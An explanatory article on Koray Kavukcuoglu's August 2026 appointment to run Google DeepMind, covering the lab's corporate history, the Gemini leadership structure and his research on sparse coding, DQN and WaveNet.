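# Koray Kavukcuoglu's appointment to lead Google DeepMind in August 2026

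## What Google DeepMind is and how it was run before August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Google put Koray Kavukcuoglu in day-to-day charge of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, where he had been chief technology officer. Demis Hassabis, who had led the lab and the London company it grew from, moved from chief executive to chair. The lab builds Gemini, the AI model in Google's search engine and its chat app. Axios linked the leadership change to Google's struggle to keep pace with its rivals OpenAI and Anthropic (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026).

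### What the lab makes

Gemini is a family of general-purpose AI models that take in text, images, sound and video and produce text, computer code and other output. Google uses the same name for the chat app that runs on them. The app had more than 950 million monthly users in August 2026, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, the pair of staff memos in which Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, announced the change. Before Gemini 4, each generation of models came in more than one size, including the larger, more capable Pro and the smaller, faster Flash. This allowed Google to release a new Flash model in the summer of 2026 while its most capable model was still unfinished.

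Engineers build a model of this kind in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text or other data in an enormous collection, and in doing so picks up language, facts and some ability to reason. In post-training, engineers train it further on example answers, human ratings and tasks with checkable results, so that it follows instructions and can complete jobs such as fixing software.

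Both stages need thousands of specialised chips running together. Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and needs them to train new models, to run existing ones for its users, and to rent to its cloud customers. There are too few to satisfy everyone, so part of the job of running Google DeepMind is to argue for chips. Cai (2026), in *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, reported for Reuters that the cloud division and the lab had been at odds over their shares.

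### A London company with an American owner, 2010 to 2023

Hassabis, a former child chess prodigy with degrees in computer science and cognitive neuroscience, co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) reminded staff that when the company began, many people thought AGI was science fiction and decades away.

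The young company raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from the investor Peter Thiel. Google bought it in January 2014. *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine history of the two companies, gives the price as $600 million, while other reports ranged from $400 million to $650 million. Hassabis had spent much of 2013 on the terms of the sale, which provided that DeepMind would operate as a separate entity from its new parent. After Google created Alphabet as a holding company in 2015, DeepMind became an Alphabet subsidiary and a sister company of Google.

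The separation let the company pursue long research projects with no obvious customer. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat one of the world's best players in 2016. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Google paid for this research, and DeepMind made large losses. According to The Verge Today, by 2021 the parent company badly wanted some income from its researchers.

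DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind that non-profit groups use, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). The founders reasoned that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google answered that the legal structure made no sense given how much it had invested, according to a passage from The Verge reproduced in the forum post *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*. Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

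DeepMind kept its name, its London offices and its chief executive, but it had failed to secure this arrangement in a structure that its owner could not change. Two years later, its owner changed the arrangement.

### The merger with Google Brain, April 2023

Google already had another AI research group of similar standing, Google Brain, in California. Jeff Dean, one of the company's best-known engineers, had co-founded it. Its researchers had helped invent the transformer, the neural-network design used in nearly all of today's large AI models, and had written TensorFlow, software that much of the field used to build its systems. The Next Web noted at the time of the merger that the two groups had become internal rivals.

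Google could tolerate that rivalry until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Fearing for its search business, Google then declared a "code red". *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) treats this episode as the first of the company's two rounds of catching up. On 20 April 2023, Pichai merged the two groups into Google DeepMind. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as the latest of several moves to keep Google from falling behind. The official explanation was similar but more politely worded. Pichai promised staff that one team with Google's computing power would make much faster progress, and Hassabis told them that the work required greater speed and simpler decision-making.

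The merger made DeepMind larger but reduced its standing. It had been an Alphabet company for several years, and Google was now folding it into the new unit, as 9to5Google reported in *Google DeepMind is now the company's combined AI team* (2023). Hassabis became chief executive of both groups. In return, Pichai expected him to lead the development of Google's most capable general AI systems and the research to help power the company's next products, according to *Google DeepMind*, the merger announcement by Pichai and Hassabis. DeepMind had never had to supply its parent's main products before.

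Other appointments made that day shaped how the lab ran for the next three years. Dean had been head of Google Research, the larger division to which Brain belonged, according to *Google Merges DeepMind and Brain AI Units* (Daily Research News, 2023). He became Google's chief scientist, serving both Google Research and Google DeepMind, and reported to Pichai rather than Hassabis. His first assignment was a series of powerful multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text. These became Gemini. Kavukcuoglu, already a research leader at DeepMind, gained authority in the merger. Zoubin Ghahramani, who had led Brain, joined the research leadership under him, and Kavukcuoglu also became head of a new Scientific Board that would oversee the whole unit's research progress and direction.

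### Product teams move into the lab, 2024 and 2025

After the merger, some Google Research teams continued to build their own large models until April 2024, when Pichai moved them all into Google DeepMind. In *Building for our AI future*, he gave two reasons. Training large models takes so much computing power that Google would do better to concentrate it in one place, and big divisions such as Search and Cloud would have a single place to get the models they wanted to build on. Google Research kept computing systems (including quantum computers), basic work on algorithms and machine learning, and applied science. Its Responsible AI teams moved to Google DeepMind to be near the people who built the models, while some other responsibility teams had recently joined Google's central Trust and Safety group.

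Two months earlier, Google had stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after it produced historically absurd ones. Hassabis demanded more control after this failure and won it, according to The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California* (2026). The timing suggests that his demand influenced Pichai's decision, though it is unclear how much. A Google division that needed a large general-purpose model now had to get it from Hassabis's lab.

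The Gemini app, through which most people used the lab's models, still belonged to Knowledge and Information, the division responsible for Search and advertising. In October 2024 Pichai moved the app team to the lab, and its head, Sissie Hsiao, began reporting to Hassabis, according to Mobile World Live's *Google moves Gemini AI team to DeepMind*. In *The AI opportunity*, Pichai (2024) listed benefits including better feedback loops, quicker release of new models in the app and more efficient post-training. Conversations in the app show where a model misunderstands a request or gives a poor answer, and engineers can correct these faults in post-training. While the app and the model sat in different divisions, what one team learned from users had to pass between divisions before the other could act on it.

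The third addition was the tools for outside programmers. On 9 January 2025 Logan Kilpatrick, who led the product, announced that Google AI Studio and the Gemini API were moving to Google DeepMind with their teams. AI Studio is a website where developers try out Gemini models, and the API lets their own software send requests to them. Kilpatrick said the move was meant to "accelerate the research to developer pipeline", according to Neowin's *More teams are merging into Google DeepMind*. Before the move, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, had disagreed about how fast product features were progressing, according to a report by The Information that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 cites in *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (2026).

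In less than two years the lab had taken charge of every stage from research idea to finished service. Hassabis took some pride in this, and in August 2026 told staff that they had become "the AI engine room of Google". A late project in 2016 had been a matter for DeepMind alone, but by 2025 a late Gemini model held up the app and the developers who paid for access, and left Search with an older model than its rivals had. Hassabis ran a far larger organisation than the one he had sold, and Google had far more reason to interfere in it. Cai writes that Google had been chipping away at the lab's autonomy since 2014.

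### What the titles mean

Titles at Google indicate power only loosely, and the most reliable way to interpret them is by what their holders run. The chief executive of a unit, as Hassabis was, heads an organisation with its own name and identity inside the larger company, picks its leaders, sets its plans and represents it publicly. That person still ranks below Pichai, who decides which teams belong to which unit, as the moves of 2023 to 2025 show.

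A chief technology officer is responsible for which systems to build and how to build them. At Google DeepMind, the chief technology officer reported to Hassabis, the chief executive, who decided how much authority to delegate.

Senior vice president is one of the highest ranks below Pichai, and the jobs that come with it vary in size. Nick Fox received the title in October 2024 together with Search, advertising, maps and shopping, the businesses that earn most of Google's money. James Manyika held it while overseeing Google Research. These examples suggest that Kavukcuoglu's title doesn't imply a small job, but unlike "chief executive", it doesn't imply that he runs a separate organization. Three engineers at the lab told Nolan that losing a chief executive without getting another meant the rest of the company was partly absorbing them. A Google spokesperson replied that the lab would keep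 separate leadership and its research autonomy.

The title of chair is the hardest to define. In an ordinary company, the chair leads the board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive. Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, and its head reports to Pichai. In the August memos, Pichai and Hassabis wrote about strategy and advice, and neither mentioned a power to dismiss the unit's head.

### Who ran the lab before the change

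In mid-2026, Hassabis formally ran Google DeepMind and reported to Pichai, but he also had other work, including Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Two of the people who spoke to Cai said he had handed much of the management of Gemini to deputies shortly after starting the project in 2023. One engineer told Nolan they had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office. Google disputed that he was absent, saying he worked across both London and California time zones and regularly visited the company's headquarters in Mountain View.

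Dean worked outside Hassabis's chain of command and provided technical leadership as chief scientist and as one of Gemini's original technical leads. He left on the day of the announcement to found the company Discovery Loop with three colleagues, including Oriol Vinyals, another of Gemini's original technical leads.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin had no executive title. He had largely withdrawn from the company's daily business but returned to its AI work after ChatGPT appeared, and employees described him as hands-on with the Gemini teams. One of Cai's sources said that Brin used his implicit power as a co-founder to steer resources towards areas he favoured, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help.

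The August memos also mention a "Josh" three times, each time alongside Kavukcuoglu and without a surname. This is almost certainly Josh Woodward, the Google vice president who took over the Gemini app from Hsiao in the spring of 2025. Pichai and Hassabis put "Josh" among the lab's leaders, which would fit the head of its main consumer product. Woodward had also dealt with the developer side of the business earlier, and Gizmochina lists Woodward among the executives who recruited Kilpatrick from OpenAI.

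Kavukcuoglu was chief technology officer under Hassabis and, from June 2025, also Google's chief AI architect. Five people told Cai that Kavukcuoglu had taken over supervising model development more than a year before the announcement. Hassabis wrote to staff on 5 August that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while".

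## Kavukcuoglu's research: from a doctorate with Yann LeCun to DQN and WaveNet

Pichai wrote in an August 2026 memo that Kavukcuoglu had "led the way" on two DeepMind breakthroughs: DQN (2013), which learned to play video games, and WaveNet (2016), which generated speech. Google's official biography of him, *Koray Kavukcuoglu*, lists the same two. Other researchers have long since replaced both methods and his earlier doctoral work.

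### Image features without labels

Kavukcuoglu (Kavukçuoğlu in Turkish) comes from Turkey and studied aerospace engineering at Middle East Technical University in Ankara, according to T-VINE's *Turkish AI pioneer Koray Kavukcuoglu takes the helm at Google DeepMind*. Şen's *Koray Kavukçuoğlu kimdir, ne mezunu?* (2026) also lists him as a graduate of that university. He then took a doctorate in computer science at New York University under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the convolutional network, a neural network that applies the same small filters across an image.

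At the time, most programs that recognised objects in pictures first turned the picture into features, such as the strength of an edge at a certain angle, and then passed these to a classifier trained on labelled examples. Engineers designed the features by hand. Kavukcuoglu's dissertation, *Learning Feature Hierarchies for Object Recognition* (2011), points out that such features worked well on natural photographs but rather poorly on other kinds of input. He wanted a program to learn its features from the images themselves, and without labels, because unlabelled images are plentiful.

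He started from an existing method called sparse coding, which approximates a small patch of an image, for example 12 by 12 pixels, by adding together a few patterns of the same size in different strengths. The patterns come from a "dictionary" that the program adjusts over many patches to make this easier. Training on natural images produces a dictionary of short edges at various positions and angles, while training on handwritten digits produces one of pen strokes. A classifier can use the list of strengths, most of them zero, as a description of the patch. But finding the right strengths takes an iterative search for every new patch, which made the method too slow for large collections of images.

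Kavukcuoglu's main idea was to train a second, much simpler function to guess the result of the search. He called the method Predictive Sparse Decomposition. For a patch x, a dictionary D and a list of strengths z, training minimises

E = ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ + α‖z − F(x)‖²

The first term measures how badly the chosen patterns rebuild the patch. The second penalizes the total strength used, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The third measures how far the guess F(x) is from the strengths found by the search, and Kavukcuoglu gave it a weight α of 1. Training alternates between searching for the best z and slightly adjusting D and F. After training, F produces the features in a single pass, without the search.

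*Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition* (2010), which Kavukcuoglu, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and LeCun first presented at a workshop in 2008, reported that the predictor was over 100 times faster than the fastest search. Its features also gave better recognition accuracy than the exact solutions. One likely reason is that exact sparse codes can change drastically when the image changes slightly, while the output of a smooth function like F can't change as abruptly. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, called the method practically successful and listed uses in images, video and audio.

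The rest of the dissertation extends this idea. One version groups similar patterns so that the features change less when an object shifts a little. Another trains on large windows of an image instead of isolated patches. Patch training had produced many shifted copies of the same edge, which wasted space in the dictionary. *Learning Convolutional Feature Hierarchies for Visual Recognition* (Kavukcuoglu, Sermanet and colleagues, 2010) also describes this second version.

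Some of the experiments gave weaker support for learning features. On a set of photographs of toys, filters with random values did surprisingly well when there were few labelled examples, and learned filters did clearly better only when there were many. The choice of simple operations between the layers mattered a great deal, especially local contrast normalisation and rectification, which here meant dropping the minus sign from negative values.

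Within a few years, convolutional networks trained directly on very large labelled datasets had overtaken this kind of unsupervised feature learning in image recognition. The work on rectification remained influential for longer. The DQN paper cites two references for its network's rectifiers, including a 2009 paper that Kavukcuoglu wrote with Kevin Jarrett, Ranzato and LeCun, though DQN's rectifiers set negative values to zero.

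He also wrote Torch7 with Ronan Collobert and Clément Farabet. It was a 2011 version of Torch, the open-source toolkit for building neural networks, and PyTorch later replaced it. Before joining DeepMind, he was on the research staff of NEC Labs America, according to Aging Analytics' *Koray Kavukcuoglu*.

### DQN: learning to play from the screen

Hassabis wrote in August 2026 that he and Kavukcuoglu had worked together for over 13 years, which puts Kavukcuoglu's arrival at DeepMind before August 2013. Kavukcuoglu began as a research scientist and founded the company's deep learning team. In December 2013, a month before Google bought the company, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described a program that learned to play games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, from the screen image and the score.

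This was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. Most earlier work combined hand-designed features with simple linear formulas, and researchers had reason to be wary of neural networks. A backgammon program called TD-Gammon had used one to reach a superhuman level some 20 years before, but early attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers were less successful. Theorists had also shown that combining Q-learning, the method DeepMind wanted to use, with a neural network could make its estimates diverge instead of settling.

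DQN (short for deep Q-network) takes the game screen as its input. The program converts each frame to greyscale, shrinks and crops it to 84 by 84 pixels, and stacks the last four frames, since a single frame can't show which way a ball is moving. Two layers of convolutional filters and one ordinary layer process this stack. The network outputs one number for each possible action, and each game has between 4 and 18 actions.

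Each number is an estimate of the action's value, written Q(s, a), which is the total reward the player can expect after taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible from then on. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount γ, slightly below 1. To play, the program picks the action with the highest estimated value. During training it also makes random moves, so that it reaches situations it would otherwise never encounter. All its moves were random at first, and the share of random moves fell to a tenth over the first million frames.

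Nobody can supply the true values for the network to copy. Q-learning gets round this by using the network's own later estimate to correct its earlier one. If an action brings a reward r and leads to a new situation s′, its value ought to equal r plus the discounted value of the best action available in s′. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the average squared difference between the two sides:

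L(θ) = average of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) ]²

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, the maximum is over all actions a′ in the new situation, and θ⁻ is an older copy of the weights. The first two terms in the brackets make up the target.

Suppose the program is playing Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and the network estimates the value of moving left at 3.2. The program moves left and the ball breaks a brick, for a reward of 1. In the new situation, the older copy of the network estimates the value of moving left at 2.0, moving right at 3.0 and staying put at 1.0. With a discount of 0.9, chosen for easy arithmetic, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7. The original estimate was too low by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25. Training then changes the weights slightly to bring the estimate closer to 3.7. If one correction closes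 a tenth of the gap, the new estimate is 3.25. If the move had ended the game, there would be no future value to add, so the target would be 1 and training would lower the estimate.

Two additions kept this process stable. One was experience replay, an older idea that DeepMind applied on a large scale. The program stored its most recent million frames of play and trained on random batches of 32. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so training on them in order teaches the network little and can create a feedback loop. A network that favours moving left, for example, mostly collects experience from the left side of the screen. Random batches mix old and new behaviour, and the program can use each experience many times. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance deteriorated severely when the researchers switched replay off.

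The other addition, the separate target network, came in the 2015 version. When the program computes its targets from the estimates of the network it is training, each correction to the weights also changes the targets. DeepMind therefore computed the targets with a frozen copy of the network, the θ⁻ in the formula, and refreshed the copy only every 10,000 updates.

### What the Atari results showed

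For the 2013 paper, the researchers trained a new network for each of seven games, keeping the design and settings the same except in Space Invaders. The program normally acted on every fourth frame, but this made the blinking lasers in Space Invaders invisible, so there it acted on every third. During training, they also counted every gain in score as 1 and every loss as −1, which let the same settings work across games but meant the program couldn't distinguish large rewards from small ones.

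| Game | Random play | Best earlier learning method | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the human expert, one person with about two hours of practice at each game, at Breakout, Enduro and Pong. It was far behind the expert at Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which require longer-term planning. Mnih and colleagues claimed the best results to date on six of the seven games, all except Space Invaders, where an evolutionary method had a higher single-game score.

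The longer version, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, appeared in Nature in February 2015. It covered 49 games, again using one design for all of them but training a separate network for each, on 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. The researchers scaled the scores so that random play was 0% and a professional games tester was 100%. DQN reached at least 75% on 29 of the games and did better than the best earlier learning methods on 43.

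"Human-level" was a generous description of DQN. When DeepMind researchers tested it a year later on 57 games, starting from positions taken from human play, its median score was only 47.5% of the human score. Its average was 121.9%, but a few games with enormous scores had pulled that up. The neural network also wasn't responsible for all of the advance. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) built some of the assumptions in DQN's design into simple linear features and got competitive results without a deep network. However, their features were made for Atari screens, while DQN had learned its own from the pixels.

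Later programs improved on nearly every part of DQN and replaced it. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes a 2020 program that succeeded on 57 games with the help of a controller that adjusted how the program learned in each game.

DeepMind soon offered an alternative to experience replay. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran many copies of a game at once on an ordinary 16-core processor. Each copy is at a different point in the game, so the experience is varied and the program doesn't need to store old frames. Their best method, A3C, trains one output to choose actions and another to estimate how well the game is going. It makes an action more likely when the result is better than that estimate. After four days of training without a graphics chip, A3C averaged 623.0% of the human score over 57 games, while the best earlier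 method averaged 463.6% after eight days with one. The earlier method still had the higher median, 127.6% against 112.6%. A3C's successors include IMPALA, a 2018 system that spreads the work over many machines. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits IMPALA with good performance on many tasks at once.

### WaveNet: speech one sample at a time

Computer speech in 2016 came mainly from two kinds of system. Concatenative systems joined short pieces of a speaker's recordings into new sentences. Parametric systems used a statistical model to predict a compact description of the sound, which another program turned into often muffled audio. *WaveNet* (van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues, 2016) introduced a model that generated the sound wave directly.

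A digital recording is a long list of numbers called samples, here 16,000 for each second. WaveNet treats the probability of a whole recording as a product of predictions, one for each sample given all the samples before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

The researchers reduced the 65,536 possible values of a sample to 256. For each new sample, the network assigns a probability to each of the 256 values. The program then draws one value at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the list. Large language models such as Gemini write text in a similar way, using pieces of text instead of samples.

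WaveNet consists of layers of convolutions, each of which combines values from different moments. The convolutions are causal, meaning that the output for a given moment depends only on that moment and earlier ones. Otherwise the network could learn to "predict" a sample by copying it from the input.

They are also dilated, which solves a problem of reach. If every layer combines two neighbouring values, ten layers cover only 10 + 2 − 1 = 11 samples, less than a thousandth of a second. A dilated layer combines values that are further apart. The first layer in WaveNet combines neighbours, the second combines values two steps apart, the third four steps, and so on up to 512 steps in the tenth. The receptive field, the stretch of sound that can affect one prediction, is then

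1 + (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 1 + 1,023 = 1,024 samples

or 64 milliseconds. Each added layer roughly doubles the reach at about the same cost. The researchers repeated the sequence to go further, and their speech system had a receptive field of 240 milliseconds.

A network trained only on speech recordings produces a smooth babble of word-like noises, sometimes with sounds of breathing and mouth movements. To make it read a text, the researchers also gave it information derived from the text, such as which speech sounds to make and for how long. At first, WaveNet sometimes stressed the wrong words, because the 240 milliseconds of preceding audio it used were too short to capture a sentence's intonation. The researchers corrected this by adding pitch predictions from a separate model.

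In the main test, paid native speakers rated single sentences for naturalness from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), without knowing which system had produced them. All the systems were trained on the same recordings.

| | US English | Mandarin Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric system | 3.67 | 3.79 |
| Concatenative system | 3.86 | 3.47 |
| WaveNet | 4.21 | 4.08 |
| Recorded human speech | 4.55 | 4.21 |

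In English, human speech scored 4.55 and the best earlier system 3.86, a gap of 0.69 points. WaveNet reduced the gap to 0.34, or by 51%. In Mandarin, it reduced the gap from 0.42 to 0.13, or by 69%, but the improvement was harder to hear than this percentage suggests. When listeners compared WaveNet directly with the parametric system in Mandarin, 58% had no preference, 29% preferred WaveNet and 13% preferred the older system. In English, 49% preferred WaveNet and 20% preferred the older concatenative system.

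### From the laboratory to Google Assistant

WaveNet generated speech far too slowly for use in a product. During training, it could process all the samples of a recording in parallel because the whole recording was available, but when generating speech it had to finish each sample before starting the next. *Parallel WaveNet* (van den Oord, Li and colleagues, 2017) reported that an improved version of the original generated 172 samples per second on a graphics chip. That version needed 24,000 samples for each second of speech, so one second took about 140 seconds to produce.

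Their solution was to have the slow network train a fast one. The fast network, called the student, starts with a full-length sequence of random noise and turns it into speech. Because all the noise is available from the start, the student can compute every sample at the same time. The original WaveNet, called the teacher, then computes how probable the student's sound is, and training adjusts the student to reduce

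D(student, teacher) = H(student, teacher) − H(student)

The first term on the right is large when the student produces sounds that are improbable according to the teacher. The second measures how varied the student's output is. Without it, a student trained only to maximise probability would produce near silence, because the single most probable recording is close to silent, just as the most probable value of random hiss at every moment is zero. Even with both terms, the student could drift into whispering, so the researchers added another term that compared the loudness of different frequencies in the student's output with that in human speech.

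The student generated more than 500,000 samples per second, about 2,900 times as many as the teacher and over 20 times faster than real time. Listeners gave the student and teacher the same score, 4.41, compared with 4.19 for a concatenative system. By November 2017, Google Assistant was using the student to answer millions of people in several English and Japanese voices. Van den Oord and colleagues wrote that fitting the network into Google's production systems had taken as much effort as the research, and credited DeepMind's applied group and Google's speech team with that work.

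Newer methods soon overtook this one too. Yamamoto, Song and Kim (2019), in *Probability Density Distillation with Generative Adversarial Networks for High-Quality Parallel Waveform Generation*, added a second network that learned to tell real speech from generated speech, and trained the student to generate speech that this network would classify as real. In their tests, the new student outperformed earlier students and its WaveNet teacher.

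### How much of this was his own work

Kavukcuoglu is second of seven authors on the 2013 DQN paper, after Volodymyr Mnih, and second of 19 on the Nature paper. The first author of a machine-learning paper has usually done most of the hands-on work, but the Nature paper lists Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and David Silver as equal contributors. Its contribution note also lists Kavukcuoglu among those who developed and tested the algorithms and those who managed the project. Pichai's phrase "led the way" is therefore fair for DQN, provided that Mnih and Silver get the same credit.

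The case for crediting Kavukcuoglu with WaveNet is weaker. He is last of nine authors on the original paper, which has no contribution note, and the acknowledgements thank Hassabis for managing the project. On *Parallel WaveNet* he is sixth of 22. He did, however, co-write a 2016 paper with two others on generating images pixel by pixel, an approach that van den Oord and colleagues adapted to sound. His last place on the WaveNet paper would fit a team leader who supervised the work, and Google's biography credits the two breakthroughs only to "his team". He was also last of eight authors on the A3C paper.

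The citation for Kavukcuoglu's 2022 fellowship, in the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Koray Kavukcuoglu FREng*, mentions both his technical knowledge and the managerial skills needed to run a large research organisation. According to The Next Web, LeCun considers his former student a great engineer who picked up rare skills in research management as his career advanced.

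## From research leader to Google's chief AI architect, 2017 to 2025

Kavukcuoglu joined DeepMind as a researcher in 2012, according to Albergotti (2025), in *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*. When Google was in talks to buy the company, which then had about 55 or 60 people, Jeff Dean flew to London with colleagues, sat through a day of presentations and then asked to see the code. Kavukcuoglu went through the files with Dean and explained the idea behind each one. He could do this because he reviewed nearly all the code at DeepMind, he recalled in a May 2026 conversation transcribed by The Transcript Desk, in *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*.

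By September 2019 he was director of research, the title DeepMind used to introduce him in *Towards the future* (2019), an episode of its podcast. He described the attempt to build a general-purpose learning system and showed the presenter around the company's headquarters. The episode suggests that his responsibilities already extended well beyond the deep learning team he had founded.

Kavukcuoglu was vice president of research and technology in 2022, when the Royal Academy of Engineering elected him a fellow. The academy recognised him for applying AI to real-world problems and for his research on deep learning, generative models and reinforcement learning. The merger of April 2023 brought researchers from Google Brain under him. By June 2025 he was chief technology officer of the combined lab. According to Google's official biography, the main duty of that post is to lead the development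 of its generative AI models.

### Who did what on Gemini

Before 2023, Google and DeepMind were each building general-purpose models. Oriol Vinyals led some of this work at DeepMind, while Dean helped direct Google's PaLM language models and Pathways, a project to make one model do many tasks. Dean told the same gathering that he had written a half-page memo calling it silly to divide the company's ideas and computing power this way. Hassabis also gave limited computing power as a reason for the merger, in an interview reported in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The name Gemini, Latin for "twins", refers to the two groups.

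Kavukcuoglu's account of the merger is mostly about organisation. Ten years earlier, he said, AI research was more academic and mainly exploratory, so it mattered less how a team was organised. A model like Gemini needs many researchers working on one thing. The researchers also had to work across an eight-hour time difference between London and California, which Dean called a poor recipe for collaboration.

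The technical report on the first models, *Gemini* (December 2023), has a list of contributors that shows how Google divided the work. Thirty-six people led 16 sub-teams, which covered areas such as text, data, safety and computing infrastructure. Above them were four people in two roles:

| Role | Responsible for | Held by |
|---|---|---|
| Program lead | Organisation of the Gemini effort | Demis Hassabis, Koray Kavukcuoglu |
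| Overall technical lead | Technical direction of the Gemini effort | Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals |

The project was a large job to organise because contributors came from Google DeepMind, Google Research, the Search and advertising division, Cloud and several other parts of the company, and many of them had managers outside the lab. Hassabis reportedly left much of the management to deputies early on, so Kavukcuoglu probably did a good deal of this work.

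The technical leads were responsible for what kind of model Google would build. Dean wanted a single model that could handle text, images and sound, and he wanted it to be sparse, meaning that only some parts of the network are active for each task. This lets engineers make a model larger without a matching rise in the computation needed for each answer. Vinyals had worked with Dean and Geoffrey Hinton on distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one or a group of them, much as WaveNet's fast student model learned from its slow teacher. In one early experiment, they trained 50 image-recognition models on 300 million pictures and distilled them into one model, which Vinyals said was much more accurate than any single model trained directly on the pictures. Google has since used distillation to transfer much of the ability of its Pro models to the cheaper Flash models.

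Noam Shazeer became the third technical lead in August 2024. Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, had left Google and founded the chatbot company Character.AI in 2021. Google paid billions of dollars to license Character.AI's technology and bring him and some of his colleagues back, according to *Google appoints former Character.AI founder as co-lead of its AI models* (Cai, 2024).

### Was Kavukcuoglu a Gemini co-lead?

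Press accounts conflict on whether Kavukcuoglu was a co-lead of Gemini. The Next Web wrote in August 2026 that he was the only one of Gemini's co-leads still at Google. The Transcript Desk also called Dean, Kavukcuoglu, Shazeer and Vinyals, the four men in the May 2026 conversation, "co-leads". But the interviewer in *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer* (2026), a podcast transcript, introduced the two guests as "two of the three co-leads". If Vinyals was the third, this count excludes Kavukcuoglu. Reuters reported that the company memo announcing Shazeer's appointment in 2024 also named Dean and Vinyals as the other co-leaders.

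Most of the confusion comes from using "co-lead" for two different jobs. Kavukcuoglu and Hassabis led the Gemini program together, and they have equal credit in the 2023 report. The technical co-leads were Dean, Vinyals and, from 2024, Shazeer. The Next Web's claim needs correction under either meaning, because Hassabis, the other program lead, stayed at Google as the lab's chair, and none of the three technical co-leads remained by August 2026.

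### The man Brin messaged

After Kavukcuoglu's promotion in June 2025, Erin Woo profiled him for The Information in *How Google's New AI Architect Plans to Spread Gemini Everywhere* (2025). Woo spoke to nine current and former Google employees who had worked with him directly. They described him as a fixer who had become indispensable to Gemini over the previous two years, partly because he could manage the lab's big egos. Sergey Brin messaged Kavukcuoglu when he wanted more chips for a team, a researcher hired or an employee moved to another department.

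This kind of work can shape a model as much as a technical decision does. Researchers can't test a promising idea on a large model without chips, so Kavukcuoglu could influence which ideas went into Gemini without designing any of them. The arrangement also suited Brin. He was working on Gemini (the 2023 report lists him among its core contributors) but had no executive title, so he needed someone with formal authority to carry out his wishes.

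Two people gave Reuters a similar account in 2026. One said Kavukcuoglu had Brin's backing. The other said that Kavukcuoglu, rather than Hassabis, was the lab's main contact for Google Cloud even before he moved to California, and he was gaining a reputation elsewhere in the company as more attuned to commercial needs.

Woo credited him with helping to oversee a "remarkable turnaround", in which Gemini went from trailing its competitors to topping industry leaderboards. But two of Cai's sources said that limited computing power and disagreements between Gemini's many project leaders had left too few resources for important areas such as coding. If they are right, Kavukcuoglu failed to settle some of those disagreements, or settled them badly.

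### Chief AI architect, June 2025

On 11 June 2025, Pichai told company leaders in a memo that Kavukcuoglu would become Google's chief AI architect, a new post. He was to bring Google's models into its products faster, "with the goal of more seamless integration, faster iteration, and greater efficiency", according to the memo, which Reuters quoted in *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (Babu and Cai, 2025).

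Gemini was doing well in some important tests by then, but Google's products hadn't kept up. Albergotti reported that Kavukcuoglu had already spent several months working with product leaders and had been briefing people around the company on what future models would probably be able to do, so that they could plan products before the models were finished. The appointment made this work a formal job.

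Google also had financial reasons to hurry. Alphabet expected to spend $75 billion on capital investments that year, and investors wanted a return on the part that went to AI. In May the company had announced a $249.99-a-month subscription for heavy users of its AI. Some people were starting to use ChatGPT instead of a search engine, and Google was offering buyouts to staff in its Search organisation.

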